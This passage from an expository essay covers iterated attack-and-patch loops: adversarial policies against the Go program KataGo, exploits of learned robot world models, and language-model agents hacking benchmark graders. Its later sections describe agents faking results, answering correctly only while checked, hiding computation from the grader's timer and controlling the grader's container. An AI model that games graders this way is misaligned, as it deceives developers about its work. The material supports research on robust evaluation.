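Avida itself may be one of the quiet cases. Chris Adami, who led its development, told O'Neill that in the early days his team would leave it running overnight and find in the morning that a bug had led evolution to a strange result. They needed about five years to get to know the system well enough. Later, creationists who disliked the results repeatedly downloaded the program, hoping to find a fatal flaw. By 2005, Ofria told Discover, they had found a few minor glitches and nothing serious. Ofria is not a neutral source, and the creationists wanted a reason to reject the research, not a high score, but probably few simulators of the time had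 so many hostile testers. Even so, when Ofria added a new test to Avida for his replication experiment, evolution found one way around it and then another.

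## Go programs retrained after each successful attack

Few of the stories about evolved creatures record how much searching followed each patch. For the board game Go, researchers have counted the rounds of attack and retraining, measured the computing time used by attackers and defenders, and trained new attackers against the patched program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. KataGo learned by playing against itself.

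In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions, and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for the likely reply to a move but couldn't access the network's weights.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. In the first exploit, the attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early. KataGo's network predicted a win by about 134 points on average when it was one move from losing by 86. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games after using 0.13 per cent of the computing time used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that KataGo may not pass while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. A new attacker trained against the patched program found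 a different exploit.

### A ring of stones

The new attacker places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. Until late in the game, KataGo could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside, and even a player with a few months' experience might see this. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

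The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues took positions from such games and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring but hardly affected the score or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network calculates whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play had seldom exposed the mistake.

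The attacker won 97 per cent of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well beyond human strength. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent. Training the attacker took 14 per cent as much computing time as training KataGo. Yet the attacker plays like a novice, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its method from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start.

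### Three defences

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker had stopped winning, even against a KataGo that searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, again using rings.

According to the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training could fix, or so many misjudgements that someone could always train a new attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three defences.

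The first defence was Wu's continued training on ring positions. The second was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the defender trained until it reliably beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. The defender played about 18 per cent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained this program from scratch to about the level of the best human players.

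| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing time, as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| More positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
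| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then forbids the recapture it needs. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and from the December ring attack to KataGo's training. This cut the gift attacker's win rate from 91 per cent to zero and the ring attacker's from 65 per cent to 3. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker for another 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than 1 per cent of the GPU-days used to train KataGo. After this training, the attacker beat the KataGo version released in May.

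The vision transformer's result shows that convolution was not the cause. The first ring attacker, which had never played against the transformer before, still won 2.5 per cent of their games. The figure in the last column is high mostly because the transformer had received little training.

The ninth and last attacker, which trained for longer than most of the others, beat the latest defender and every earlier one. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight had done badly once the defender searched even a little, so if the loop had stopped at round eight, the exploits might have seemed to be running out. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had got stuck. The researchers ended the loop because they had used up their computing budget.

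All nine attackers used rings, varying the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. A human player who can stop one version can stop them all, but KataGo had to learn to stop each one almost separately. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts this pattern, and KataGo is a clearer example of it than Eurisko's fleets. The gift attack shows that rings were not KataGo's only weakness.

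The defences helped against some attackers. Two separate attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against the final defender won most games when it searched 512 positions per move, but only about one in twenty when it searched 4,096. The ninth attacker still won 42 per cent when the defender searched 65,536. The final defender was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing about two games in three to the original KataGo.

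The nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days and the nine rounds of defence took 282, so finding a new exploit took about 18 times as much compute as patching a known one. The percentages in the table make the attacks' share look small because they count all of the defender's training, most of which went into learning Go. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, so that a defender can train on many more of them.

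### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

KataGo's ordinary play remains superhuman. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, beat it two games to one in July 2026 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026), but he had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). A month later Ke Jie, a former world champion, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically, even after giving them nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). The article gives no test results, so his remark is only weak evidence about the newest networks.

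Results from other fields are mixed. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that retraining the losing program alone did not stop the paper's attacks in multi-player games. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained wind-farm controllers against adversaries that falsify sensor readings, and concluded that none of the training schemes it tried was likely to ever stabilize.

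*GPT-Red* (2026) is more encouraging. It trained an attacking language model against several defending ones, and the defenders' resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the material a model reads) rose fairly steadily on attacks kept out of training. Attackers trained against an unchanging defender learned mainly to beat that one, so the variety of defenders probably helped. Even so, resisting attacks kept out of training is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting a new attacker trained against the finished model, which KataGo's defences failed to do.

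### A loop that must end

One version of this loop provably ends. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) studied a robot that plans a path while an opponent decides where to put sensors. Its method, the double oracle algorithm, applies to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, and a player may mix strategies by choosing among them at random. Two mixes form an equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching from their own mix while the other player's stays the same.

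1. Give each side a list containing one strategy.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which both sides may use only the strategies on their lists.
3. For each side, search the full game for a best response, meaning a strategy that scores highest against the other side's mix.
4. If neither best response improves on what its side already gets, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the lists and return to step 2.

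The loop always ends. If it doesn't stop in a given round, one side has a best response that scores more than its current mix. This response can't already be on the list, because the mixes are an equilibrium of the small game and no listed strategy improves on them. So every round except the last adds at least one new strategy. If the two sides have m and n strategies respectively, the lists can grow at most m + n − 2 times, and the loop stops by round m + n − 1. No strategy in the full game then improves on either mix, so the mixes are an equilibrium of the full game too.

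In rock-paper-scissors, with both sides starting from rock, the loop runs as follows.

| Round | Each side's list | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper, which always wins |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors, which always wins |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | Nothing does better, so stop |

The proof allows five rounds, and the loop takes three. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who answered only the latest strategy would go from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper for ever. In KataGo's nine rounds, each defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers as well as the latest, so the rounds did not repeat in this way, but new variants of the ring kept appearing.

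For Go, the guarantee has almost no practical value. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a strategy must specify a move for each. Even if each position allowed only two moves, there would be 2 to the power of 10¹⁷² strategies. The proof shows that the loop ends before it has used every strategy, but no computer could ever try that many.

Much smaller games can also take very long. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which both players name a number and the higher number wins one point, or two if it is higher by exactly one. The best response to any number below the maximum is the next one up. If the numbers have 30 binary digits and both players start from zero, the loop takes about a billion rounds. The best response gains two points in every round until the last, so the exploits don't get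 smaller. Yet the solution is a single strategy, naming the highest number.

In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player picks a string of binary digits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium uses every possible string, so with 30 digits the loop again needs at least about a billion rounds. But after about 200 rounds the first player can choose at random from 100 strings, and someone who accepts a 1 per cent chance of being guessed can stop there. They note that in practice the algorithm often produces strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

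The proof also assumes that someone can find a best response in every round. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) relaxes this assumption and shows that if each response comes within ε of the best possible score, the loop ends at mixes from which neither side can gain more than ε by switching. An attacker that learns by trial and error is not guaranteed to come that close. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight of the Go experiment were probably far from the best response, and nobody could have known this from their results alone.

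### From a player's judgement to a simulator

The simulator in Go is exact, because a computer can apply the rules perfectly. The error lies in KataGo's estimate of who is winning. Like a world model, that estimate is a learned prediction of what will happen, and the attacker searches for situations where it is wrong. Retraining KataGo on ring positions is much like retraining a world model on data from a failed policy. What KataGo learned from this was narrow, which suggests that learned simulators may have the same problem. In a hand-written simulator, by contrast, a programmer may be able to remove a whole class of exploits at once, as Wang and colleagues did with their rule about passing.

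Go should be easier to patch than a robot's world model in several ways. The winner of every finished game is certain, so KataGo's developers can generate as much correct training data as they can pay for, while a robot's world model needs real-world trials. More search also makes KataGo harder to exploit because the search applies the true rules of Go, whereas a planner using a faulty world model applies faulty rules. The planner may also have full access to the world model, while the Go attackers did not have full access to KataGo.

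Simulator users can often tolerate small errors, whereas KataGo usually loses the game if it misjudges one ring of stones. In engineering, the search for a model's errors comes from the engineer's own optimizer rather than from an opponent, and the engineer can decide how hard it searches.

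## A humanoid robot trained in a learned world model and repaired seven times

Amigo and colleagues patched their learned world model seven times, using real-robot recordings of policies that had exploited it. The robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table.

The world model is a neural network with 1.4 billion parameters that generates video. Ten times per simulated second, it predicts the next image from the robot's camera, given the last few seconds of images and a command to the robot's joints and hand. A small additional network scores each image by whether it looks like part of a demonstration of the task. The world model first learned from 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot.

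The policy learned entirely inside this model, without demonstrations. Each practice run started from 32 real frames and lasted 6.4 simulated seconds. Early on, the policy found two ways to get the box without grasping it. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grip. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it, as if pulled by an "invisible force".

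Amigo and colleagues don't explain these errors. A likely cause is that a hand in a lifting pose usually held the box in the recordings, so the model had seen few empty hands in that pose and predicted a box there. Running the exploiting policy on the real robot would supply the missing images, because the camera would record an empty hand rising while the box stays on the table. This test is easy and harmless, but a policy that exploited an error about balance or force could damage the robot while supplying the correction.

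### Seven rounds of repair

The seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings, about a fifth of the final 20.9. The first round added the least, 0.19 hours, and the fifth the most, a full hour. After each round, the researchers returned to the model trained on play alone and fine-tuned it for 3,000 updates on the play data and everything collected since. They also retrained the scoring network from scratch, so each patch could correct the score as well as the dynamics. Because the earlier recordings stayed in the training data, a later patch was less likely to undo an earlier one.

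Besides the optimizer, a person wearing a headset searched for errors by exploring the world model from the inside. They noted where it went wrong, and the team collected more data on those situations. People could do this because the model takes commands that a person can produce by moving their body.

Videos generated before and after the repairs show that the box no longer teleports or follows the hand. The paper doesn't count the exploits in each round, describe any others, or say why the rounds stopped at seven. It calls the procedure only "briefly explored". The amount of data the team collected fell from 1.00 hours in the fifth round to 0.43 in the seventh. This is weak evidence that exploits were becoming rarer, because the team collected the least data in the first round, when the model presumably had the most errors.

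### Ten trials on the real robot

What the paper does report is how often the robot lifted the box.

| Method | Where it learned | Successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Amigo and colleagues' optimizer | Repaired world model | 8 |
| Imitation | 231 demonstrations | 7 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | Repaired world model | 1 |
| Amigo and colleagues' optimizer | A smaller, less accurate world model | 0 |

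Training the final policy also searched the repaired model for exploits, and the resulting policy succeeded in eight of ten real-world trials. This is modest evidence that the search found no exploits, though only for one optimizer with one training budget. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run success rate runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, so the policy's lead over imitation could easily be chance. The two failures may have come from exploits or ordinary clumsiness.

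It is also unclear how much the repairs contributed, because the real-robot comparison includes no policy trained in the unrepaired model and none trained in a model that received 4.4 more hours of ordinary play instead of the repairs. PPO's single success is hard to interpret too. PPO trained in the same repaired model, so it may have found exploits that the other optimizer missed, but it also learned more slowly there and may never have learned the task.

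*PlayWorld* (2026) reports the same problem with another robot. In several comparison runs, fine-tuning a policy inside a world model improved the policy's results there but lowered its success rate on the real robot. The remedy was to train the world model from the start on a large, varied dataset that the robot collected by playing on its own. Policies improved in that model transferred reliably to the real robot.

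### A simulated arm repaired twice

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, repaired two learned world models, LeWM and PLDM, that predict what happens when a robot arm picks up a cube. A hand-written simulation of the arm stands in for the real world, so tests are easy to run. Their planner is a neural network that starts with a plan, runs it through the world model, and revises it eight times.

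They looked at the planner's failures and found that LeWM predicted the cube would "magically" attach to the arm after grasps that missed it. The G1's world model, a different model for a different robot, made nearly the same error. In each repair round they ran the trained planners for 3,600 episodes, mixed the results equally with expert recordings, fine-tuned the world model and retrained the planner. They did two rounds for each model and reported whichever round scored better on a separate set of validation tasks.

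| World model | Round reported | Success before | Success after | Adjusted, before | Adjusted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | First | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | Second | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56 per cent of these tasks, so the adjusted figures give the share of the remaining 44 percentage points that the planner gained. For LeWM before the repair, that is (92.7 − 56) / 44, or 83.4 per cent.

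Each planner faced 150 test tasks, so LeWM's gain amounts to three or four tasks and may be chance, while PLDM's amounts to twelve. On the validation tasks, most of PLDM's benefit came in the second round, which raised its planners' score from 83.25 to 90.33 per cent. The second round didn't help LeWM's planners, which scored 93.00 per cent before it and 92.75 after.

Sommer and Schilling write that the repair "reduces but does not eliminate" exploitation, but they do not say when it recurs. They had also restricted the planner to actions within 2.5 standard deviations of those in the demonstrations, to keep it where the world model had data. This limit is a patch to the rules, and a planner that searched longer or without it might find exploits that theirs missed.

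### World models written as programs

A neural world model has no line of code that sets when a box sticks to a hand, so its developers can correct it only with more data. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models write world models as Python programs, which could be repaired by editing the code. The programs predict the responses of seven text-based environments, including mazes, the word game Wordle and a simulated online shop.

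The repair loop looks for counterexamples, which here are recorded steps where the program's prediction disagrees with what happened.

1. Replay recorded episodes through the program and collect the counterexamples.
2. Show a language model the program, up to 16 counterexamples and a summary of what they have in common, and have it write four new versions.
3. Replay the recordings through each new version. Keep the best one only if it reduces the error score on the whole set, so that a patch can't fix the 16 examples by breaking something else.
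4. Stop if no errors remain, if 15 rounds have passed, or if no new version is an improvement. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In one maze, the program treated any text containing "Success" as a sign that the game was over. But the game's opening instructions contain that word in an example, so the program could predict victory after an ordinary move to the right. A planner searching this program might have chosen that move to win. The patch made the test for victory stricter and corrected how the program kept track of walls, which reduced the errors from 127 to 109.

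The 21 runs paired each of three language models with each of seven environments. They lasted between 3 and 11 rounds, and none converged, meaning none removed every error. None used all 15 rounds either, so every run must have stopped because the language model failed to produce a better version.

| Language model | Average rounds | Errors before repair | Errors after repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
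| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.9 | 17,510 | 3,741 | 78.6% |
| Mimo-v2.5 | 6.0 | 15,161 | 4,388 | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0 | 6,132 | 5,409 | 11.8% |

DeepSeek's programs started with the fewest errors and ended with the most. Individual runs varied even more. In one, Qwen cut the errors in a simulated science laboratory from 3,472 to 24, while four of the 21 runs removed none.

Some environments may be impossible for such a program to match exactly, but that can't be the whole explanation. On Wordle, Mimo reduced the errors from 462 to 10, while Qwen only reduced them from 475 to 446. Qwen's repairs stopped far short of what the loop's check allowed. The fixer got stuck here, much as some of the attackers in the Go experiment seem to have done.

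The error count is an imperfect measure. Qwen's Wordle program had 446 known errors and Mimo's had 10, yet Qwen's was better at predicting responses in new games, scoring 0.58 against Mimo's 0.47 on a scale of word overlap from 0 to 1. The check must have missed much of what was wrong with Mimo's program.

The counterexamples also came from recorded play, and no optimizer searched for behaviour that the program overrates. A program could therefore replay every recording correctly and still contain exploits. Bai and colleagues did test whether the programs help an agent choose its next action. In one version of their system, agents succeeded in 72.9 per cent of episodes with the repair loop and 65.0 per cent without it. That version also stores responses from the training data and repeats them when the same situation recurs. Removing this memory made its predictions less accurate, lowering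 word overlap from 0.69 to 0.57, but raised the agents' success rate to 76.4 per cent. Singh's walking robots showed a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness.

*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026), a follow-up on control tasks, also checks the plans. The planner scores every candidate plan with the learned program, then rescores the best 30 per cent in the true physics engine and chooses among those. On an object-pushing task, planning with the program alone succeeded 22 per cent of the time, and the second check closed most of the gap to planning with the true engine throughout. To be chosen, an exploit now has to score well in the true engine too. A real robot has no such engine, so each check would be a physical trial.

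### Making the simulator's errors useless

An older approach from evolutionary robotics can defeat exploits that nobody has found. It grew out of experiments at the University of Sussex with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers in a simulator with three levels of random noise in the sensors and motors, then ran them on the real robot. They scored by eye, out of ten, how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation. Each score is the average of five runs.

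| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking a light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulator without noise, one controller learned to turn exactly 90 degrees every time, which took it around the arena repeatedly without a collision. The real robot's turns were never exact, and it drifted into obstacles on the side where its controller did not detect them.

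With the simulator's noise doubled, another controller came to depend on it. When the robot faced the lamp, its two light sensors received slightly too little light to drive it forward. In the simulator, the noise kept pushing the readings over the threshold, so the robot advanced. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. The search that found these exploits used only 1,000 evaluations per run.

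Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that the noise had failed because it was the same in every trial, so controllers could count on it. He proposed building simulators in three steps:

1. Choose a small set of real interactions that are enough for the task, such as how the wheels respond to the motors, and model them.
2. Identify everything else in the simulator that could affect behaviour, and vary it at random from one trial to the next, so much that no controller can rely on it.
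3. Vary the modelled interactions as well, by about as much as they may be wrong, so that controllers learn to tolerate the difference from reality.

This works because a controller's score is its average over several trials. Suppose an honest controller scores 70 in every trial, and an exploit scores 100 when some arbitrary feature of the simulator has a certain value and 20 when it doesn't. If the feature always has that value, the exploit wins 100 to 70. If it has that value in a fraction p of trials, the exploit averages 20 + 80p, which is below 70 if p is below 62.5 per cent. The designer doesn't have to know about the exploit, only that the feature has no basis in reality. Every other exploit that depends on the feature having a particular value loses its advantage too.

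Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera robot that had to drive down a corridor, detect a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. His simulator had about 300 lines of code, two small tables of numbers, and no accurate model of the junction. The robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so nearly everywhere in the maze their readings are the same as in an endless straight corridor. Jakobi modelled the corridor and randomized the readings at the junction from trial to trial. Controllers that performed the task reliably in this crude simulator also did so on the real robot.

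Jakobi admits that the hardest part of the second step is identifying the features with no basis in reality, because they are often subtle by-products of the simulator's implementation. If he models a sensor that returns values between 0 and 13, the distribution of simulated values within that range is already such a feature. Anything that stays the same in every trial can still be exploited. OpenAI randomized the walls of its hide-and-seek arena but never varied the rule that let an agent move the box it stood on, and the seekers exploited that rule.

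With too much variation, though, the optimizer may find no controller that works. The method also can't use any real feature that the designer didn't think to model, even one that would have helped.

For a learned video model like the G1's, nobody could list the features that have no basis in reality. The model does provide some variation of its own, since it can generate different futures from the same starting images and commands. But when Amigo and colleagues generated eight versions of each of 64 real recordings kept out of training, the spread among the versions was only about two-thirds the size of their error. All eight versions therefore probably shared some of the error, and a policy can rely on shared error just as Jakobi's early controllers relied on constant noise.

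## AI attackers and fixers working on benchmark graders

Every test of a repaired robot model takes time on a real robot, so the robot experiments were limited to a few rounds and a few trials. AI benchmark graders are ordinary programs, so AI systems can attack one, patch it and attack it again within hours. Researchers can then count how many attacks still work after each round.

A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing AI systems. In the benchmarks discussed here, a language model is given a task, such as fixing a bug, and carries it out by running commands in a container, a closed-off virtual computer. A grader then checks the result, usually by running tests. Developers also train models on such tasks and use the grader's score as the reward, so a model that finds an exploit during training learns to repeat it.

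Zhong and colleagues asked three leading language models to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without doing them and without seeing the graders' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 per cent, and often found several unrelated ways to pass the same task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports 409 such tasks out of 1,860.

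### One grader for a hundred tasks

Each KernelBench task is to write a program that does a calculation on a graphics processor faster than a reference program. The grader times both programs and compares their results. All 100 first-level tasks use the same grader, and Zhong and colleagues ran their loop of hacker, fixer and solver on the tasks in parallel. The hacker had three attempts per round and received a summary of what had gone wrong after a failure. If all three attempts failed, the loop for that task stopped. If an edited grader rejected the honest solution, the fixer tried again in the next round.

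The hacker could read the grader's code but not change it, and the fixers could copy general-purpose patches from one another. The hacker and fixers all used Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model. The reference program took the place of the solver.

The test attacks came from two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which couldn't read the grader. Some attacks followed descriptions of 15 exploits that other people had published, and in the rest the models had to find their own. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on one task, from 133 attacks with known exploits, 49 attacks where it had to find its own, and 49 honest solutions.

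| Round | Grader | Known exploits that worked | Own attacks that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| 2 | Relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| 5 | As patched | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | Relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| 8 | As patched | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | Relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| 13 | As patched | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | Relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

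The fixers had produced graders that stopped attacks by failing nearly every submission. The loop kept these patches because the reference program still passed. After the run, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that the last grader had wrongly failed, and the fixer relaxed two checks. The researchers then made the same change to the graders from earlier rounds.

At round 5, the checks that blocked honest solutions were also blocking most of Gemini's attacks, which succeeded again when the grader was relaxed. Opus's attacks succeeded at the same low rates, 15 and 2 per cent, with or without the change. By round 8, other patches blocked every test attack, and the grader could accept honest solutions again without letting any of those attacks through.

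### Three failed attacks as a stopping rule

The KernelBench loop never met its own stopping rule. The researchers ended it after about 24 hours and 14 rounds (numbered from zero), while the hacker was still finding new exploits. Three weaker versions of the loop did stop on their own. The last two columns show how Opus then did against their graders, which were first relaxed in the same way where needed.

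| Hacker reads the grader | Fixers share patches | Loop stopped itself | Known exploits that worked | Own attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Round 2 | 44% | 61% |
| No | Yes | Round 5 | 2% | 6% |
| Yes | No | Round 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0% | 0% |

Opus also succeeded in 44 and 61 per cent of its attacks against the original grader, so the loop that stopped first had given no protection against Opus. The exploits were still there, and that loop's hacker failed three times because it was searching blindly.

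The two versions with read access show that a weak attacker can help build a defence against a stronger one. Reading the code let the attacker target particular checks instead of guessing, which made up for its lower ability. The resulting patches also blocked stronger models that could not read the code.

This advantage disappears if the stronger model can read the code too. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* tested this on 53 KernelBench tasks after a loop of up to 15 rounds, with newer models in every role. Claude Opus 5 failed in every attempt without the code but succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts with it, including at least one of its three attempts on 89 per cent of tasks.

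The June test was also easier than the one KataGo's defences failed, because Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the grader. They argue that an attacker without access to the code or the verdict would have submitted the same programs each time. That is true, but a model in training receives the verdict as its reward and can adapt to each patch.

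### A benchmark with many different graders

Terminal Bench tasks cover a wide range of computer work. Each task has its own tests, and the tasks share only some start-up code. Zhong and colleagues ran their loop on 77 of them, this time with a language model as the solver. Attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised itself worked 39 per cent of the time before the loop and 17 per cent after it. The success rate of eight known exploits, all found by people, fell only from 50 to 39 per cent, and at least one of them still worked on 92 per cent of tasks.

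Honest solutions also passed less often, 65 per cent of the time instead of 76. In a task that involves debugging a statistics program, the fixer added a test that compared an intermediate calculation with the reference. The test caught agents that faked the program's success, but it also rejected honest programs that used a slightly different formula. The solver in the loop makes only one attempt per patch, so its success shows only that at least one honest solution still passes.

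Some patches made graders easier to exploit. When the hacker couldn't read the grader, known exploits worked in 43 per cent of attempts before patching and 51 per cent after, excluding attempts that actually solved the task. Zhong and colleagues think the patches added new mechanisms that these exploits could take over. Lenat had said much the same about the 1982 tournament rules.

Most of the known exploits tampered with software that the grader relied on, which was possible because the agent and the grader shared a container. The follow-up removed this opportunity before the first round by copying only the files that the agent was supposed to produce into a fresh container and running the grader there. The loop then ran on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the hacker and fixer and the stronger Opus 5 as the test attacker.

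| State of the graders | Attacks without the code | Attacks with the code | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated, no patches | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The success rate of attackers with access to the code fell by nearly 10 percentage points a round in the first two rounds, but by 0.8 points a round in the last five. Some of this slowdown may come from tasks whose loops had already stopped, which left their graders unchanged. Most attacks by a strong model that could read the graders still worked at the end.

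*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* follows a few tasks patch by patch. On one KernelBench task, the hacker first tampered with the reference results and then copied them. After patches stopped both, it altered the reference program, then returned real answers only while the grader was checking them, and finally reused an old answer. After the fifth patch, three attacks failed and the loop marked the task as robust. Each patch had blocked one way of appearing fast, but the score still rewarded programs that appeared fast. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the calculation to a part of the computer that the grader's clock didn't measure.

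On a task from another benchmark, four patches seem to have been enough. Opus 5, given the code, succeeded in all three attempts before the loop and failed in all three afterwards. Three failures are weak evidence, though, since an attacker that succeeds half the time would fail three attempts in a row one time in eight.

### Tasks that no grader can check

One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times before deleting it. An agent can cheat by just deleting it. Zhong and colleagues note that the grader can't reach the underlying disk from inside a container, so it can check only that the file is gone, which is true in both cases.

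A grader computes its verdict from what it can observe. If honest work and cheating lead to the same observations, any grader must accept both or reject both, no matter how many rounds of patching it has been through. A fixer could require a log of the commands, but an agent that controls the container could forge one. The only remedies are to drop the task or to rebuild the test environment so that the grader can observe more.

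### BenchJack's ten benchmarks

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws that affect whole benchmarks. (This is not the team behind the first Go attacks.) Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to map how a benchmark scores its tasks, search the code for eight kinds of flaw, and build a working exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits earned nearly full marks on nine of them without solving any tasks.

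A second coding agent then patched each benchmark. Almost none of the original exploits worked afterwards, so a test of those exploits alone would have counted all ten patches as successes. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions from scratch, the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four of the ten. The researchers continued with those four for two more rounds.

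| Benchmark | Kind of task | Exploitable after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 6% | 0% |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 8% | 0% |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 15% | Under 10% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software | 23% | Under 10% |
| NetArena | Managing networks | 69% | Not continued |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 80% | Not continued |
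| SkillsBench | Coding | 90% | Not continued |
| Terminal-Bench | Using a command line | 95% | Not continued |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 99% | Not continued |
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 100% | Not continued |

On WebArena and OSWorld, the loop ended when a single attacker, BenchJack, searched and found no exploits. BenchJack can read all of a benchmark's code, so its failure is stronger evidence than a blind hacker's would be. But its loop has no solver, so a zero in the last column doesn't show that the patched graders still accept honest work. The four benchmarks also aren't a fair sample, because the researchers chose them for responding well to the first patches.

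On several of the other benchmarks, the agent had full control of the container in which the grader ran, so it could change or work around every patch. One SkillsBench patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and BenchJack's next exploit padded its files past that size. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts this kind of near-copy. More such patches would have blocked more versions of the trick, but the agent would still have controlled the container.

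MLE-bench had a different flaw. Its patches moved the correct answers out of the agent's reach, but the agent could still reconstruct them from data that anyone can download, and changing the grader can't make that data private.

### Why some of these loops ended

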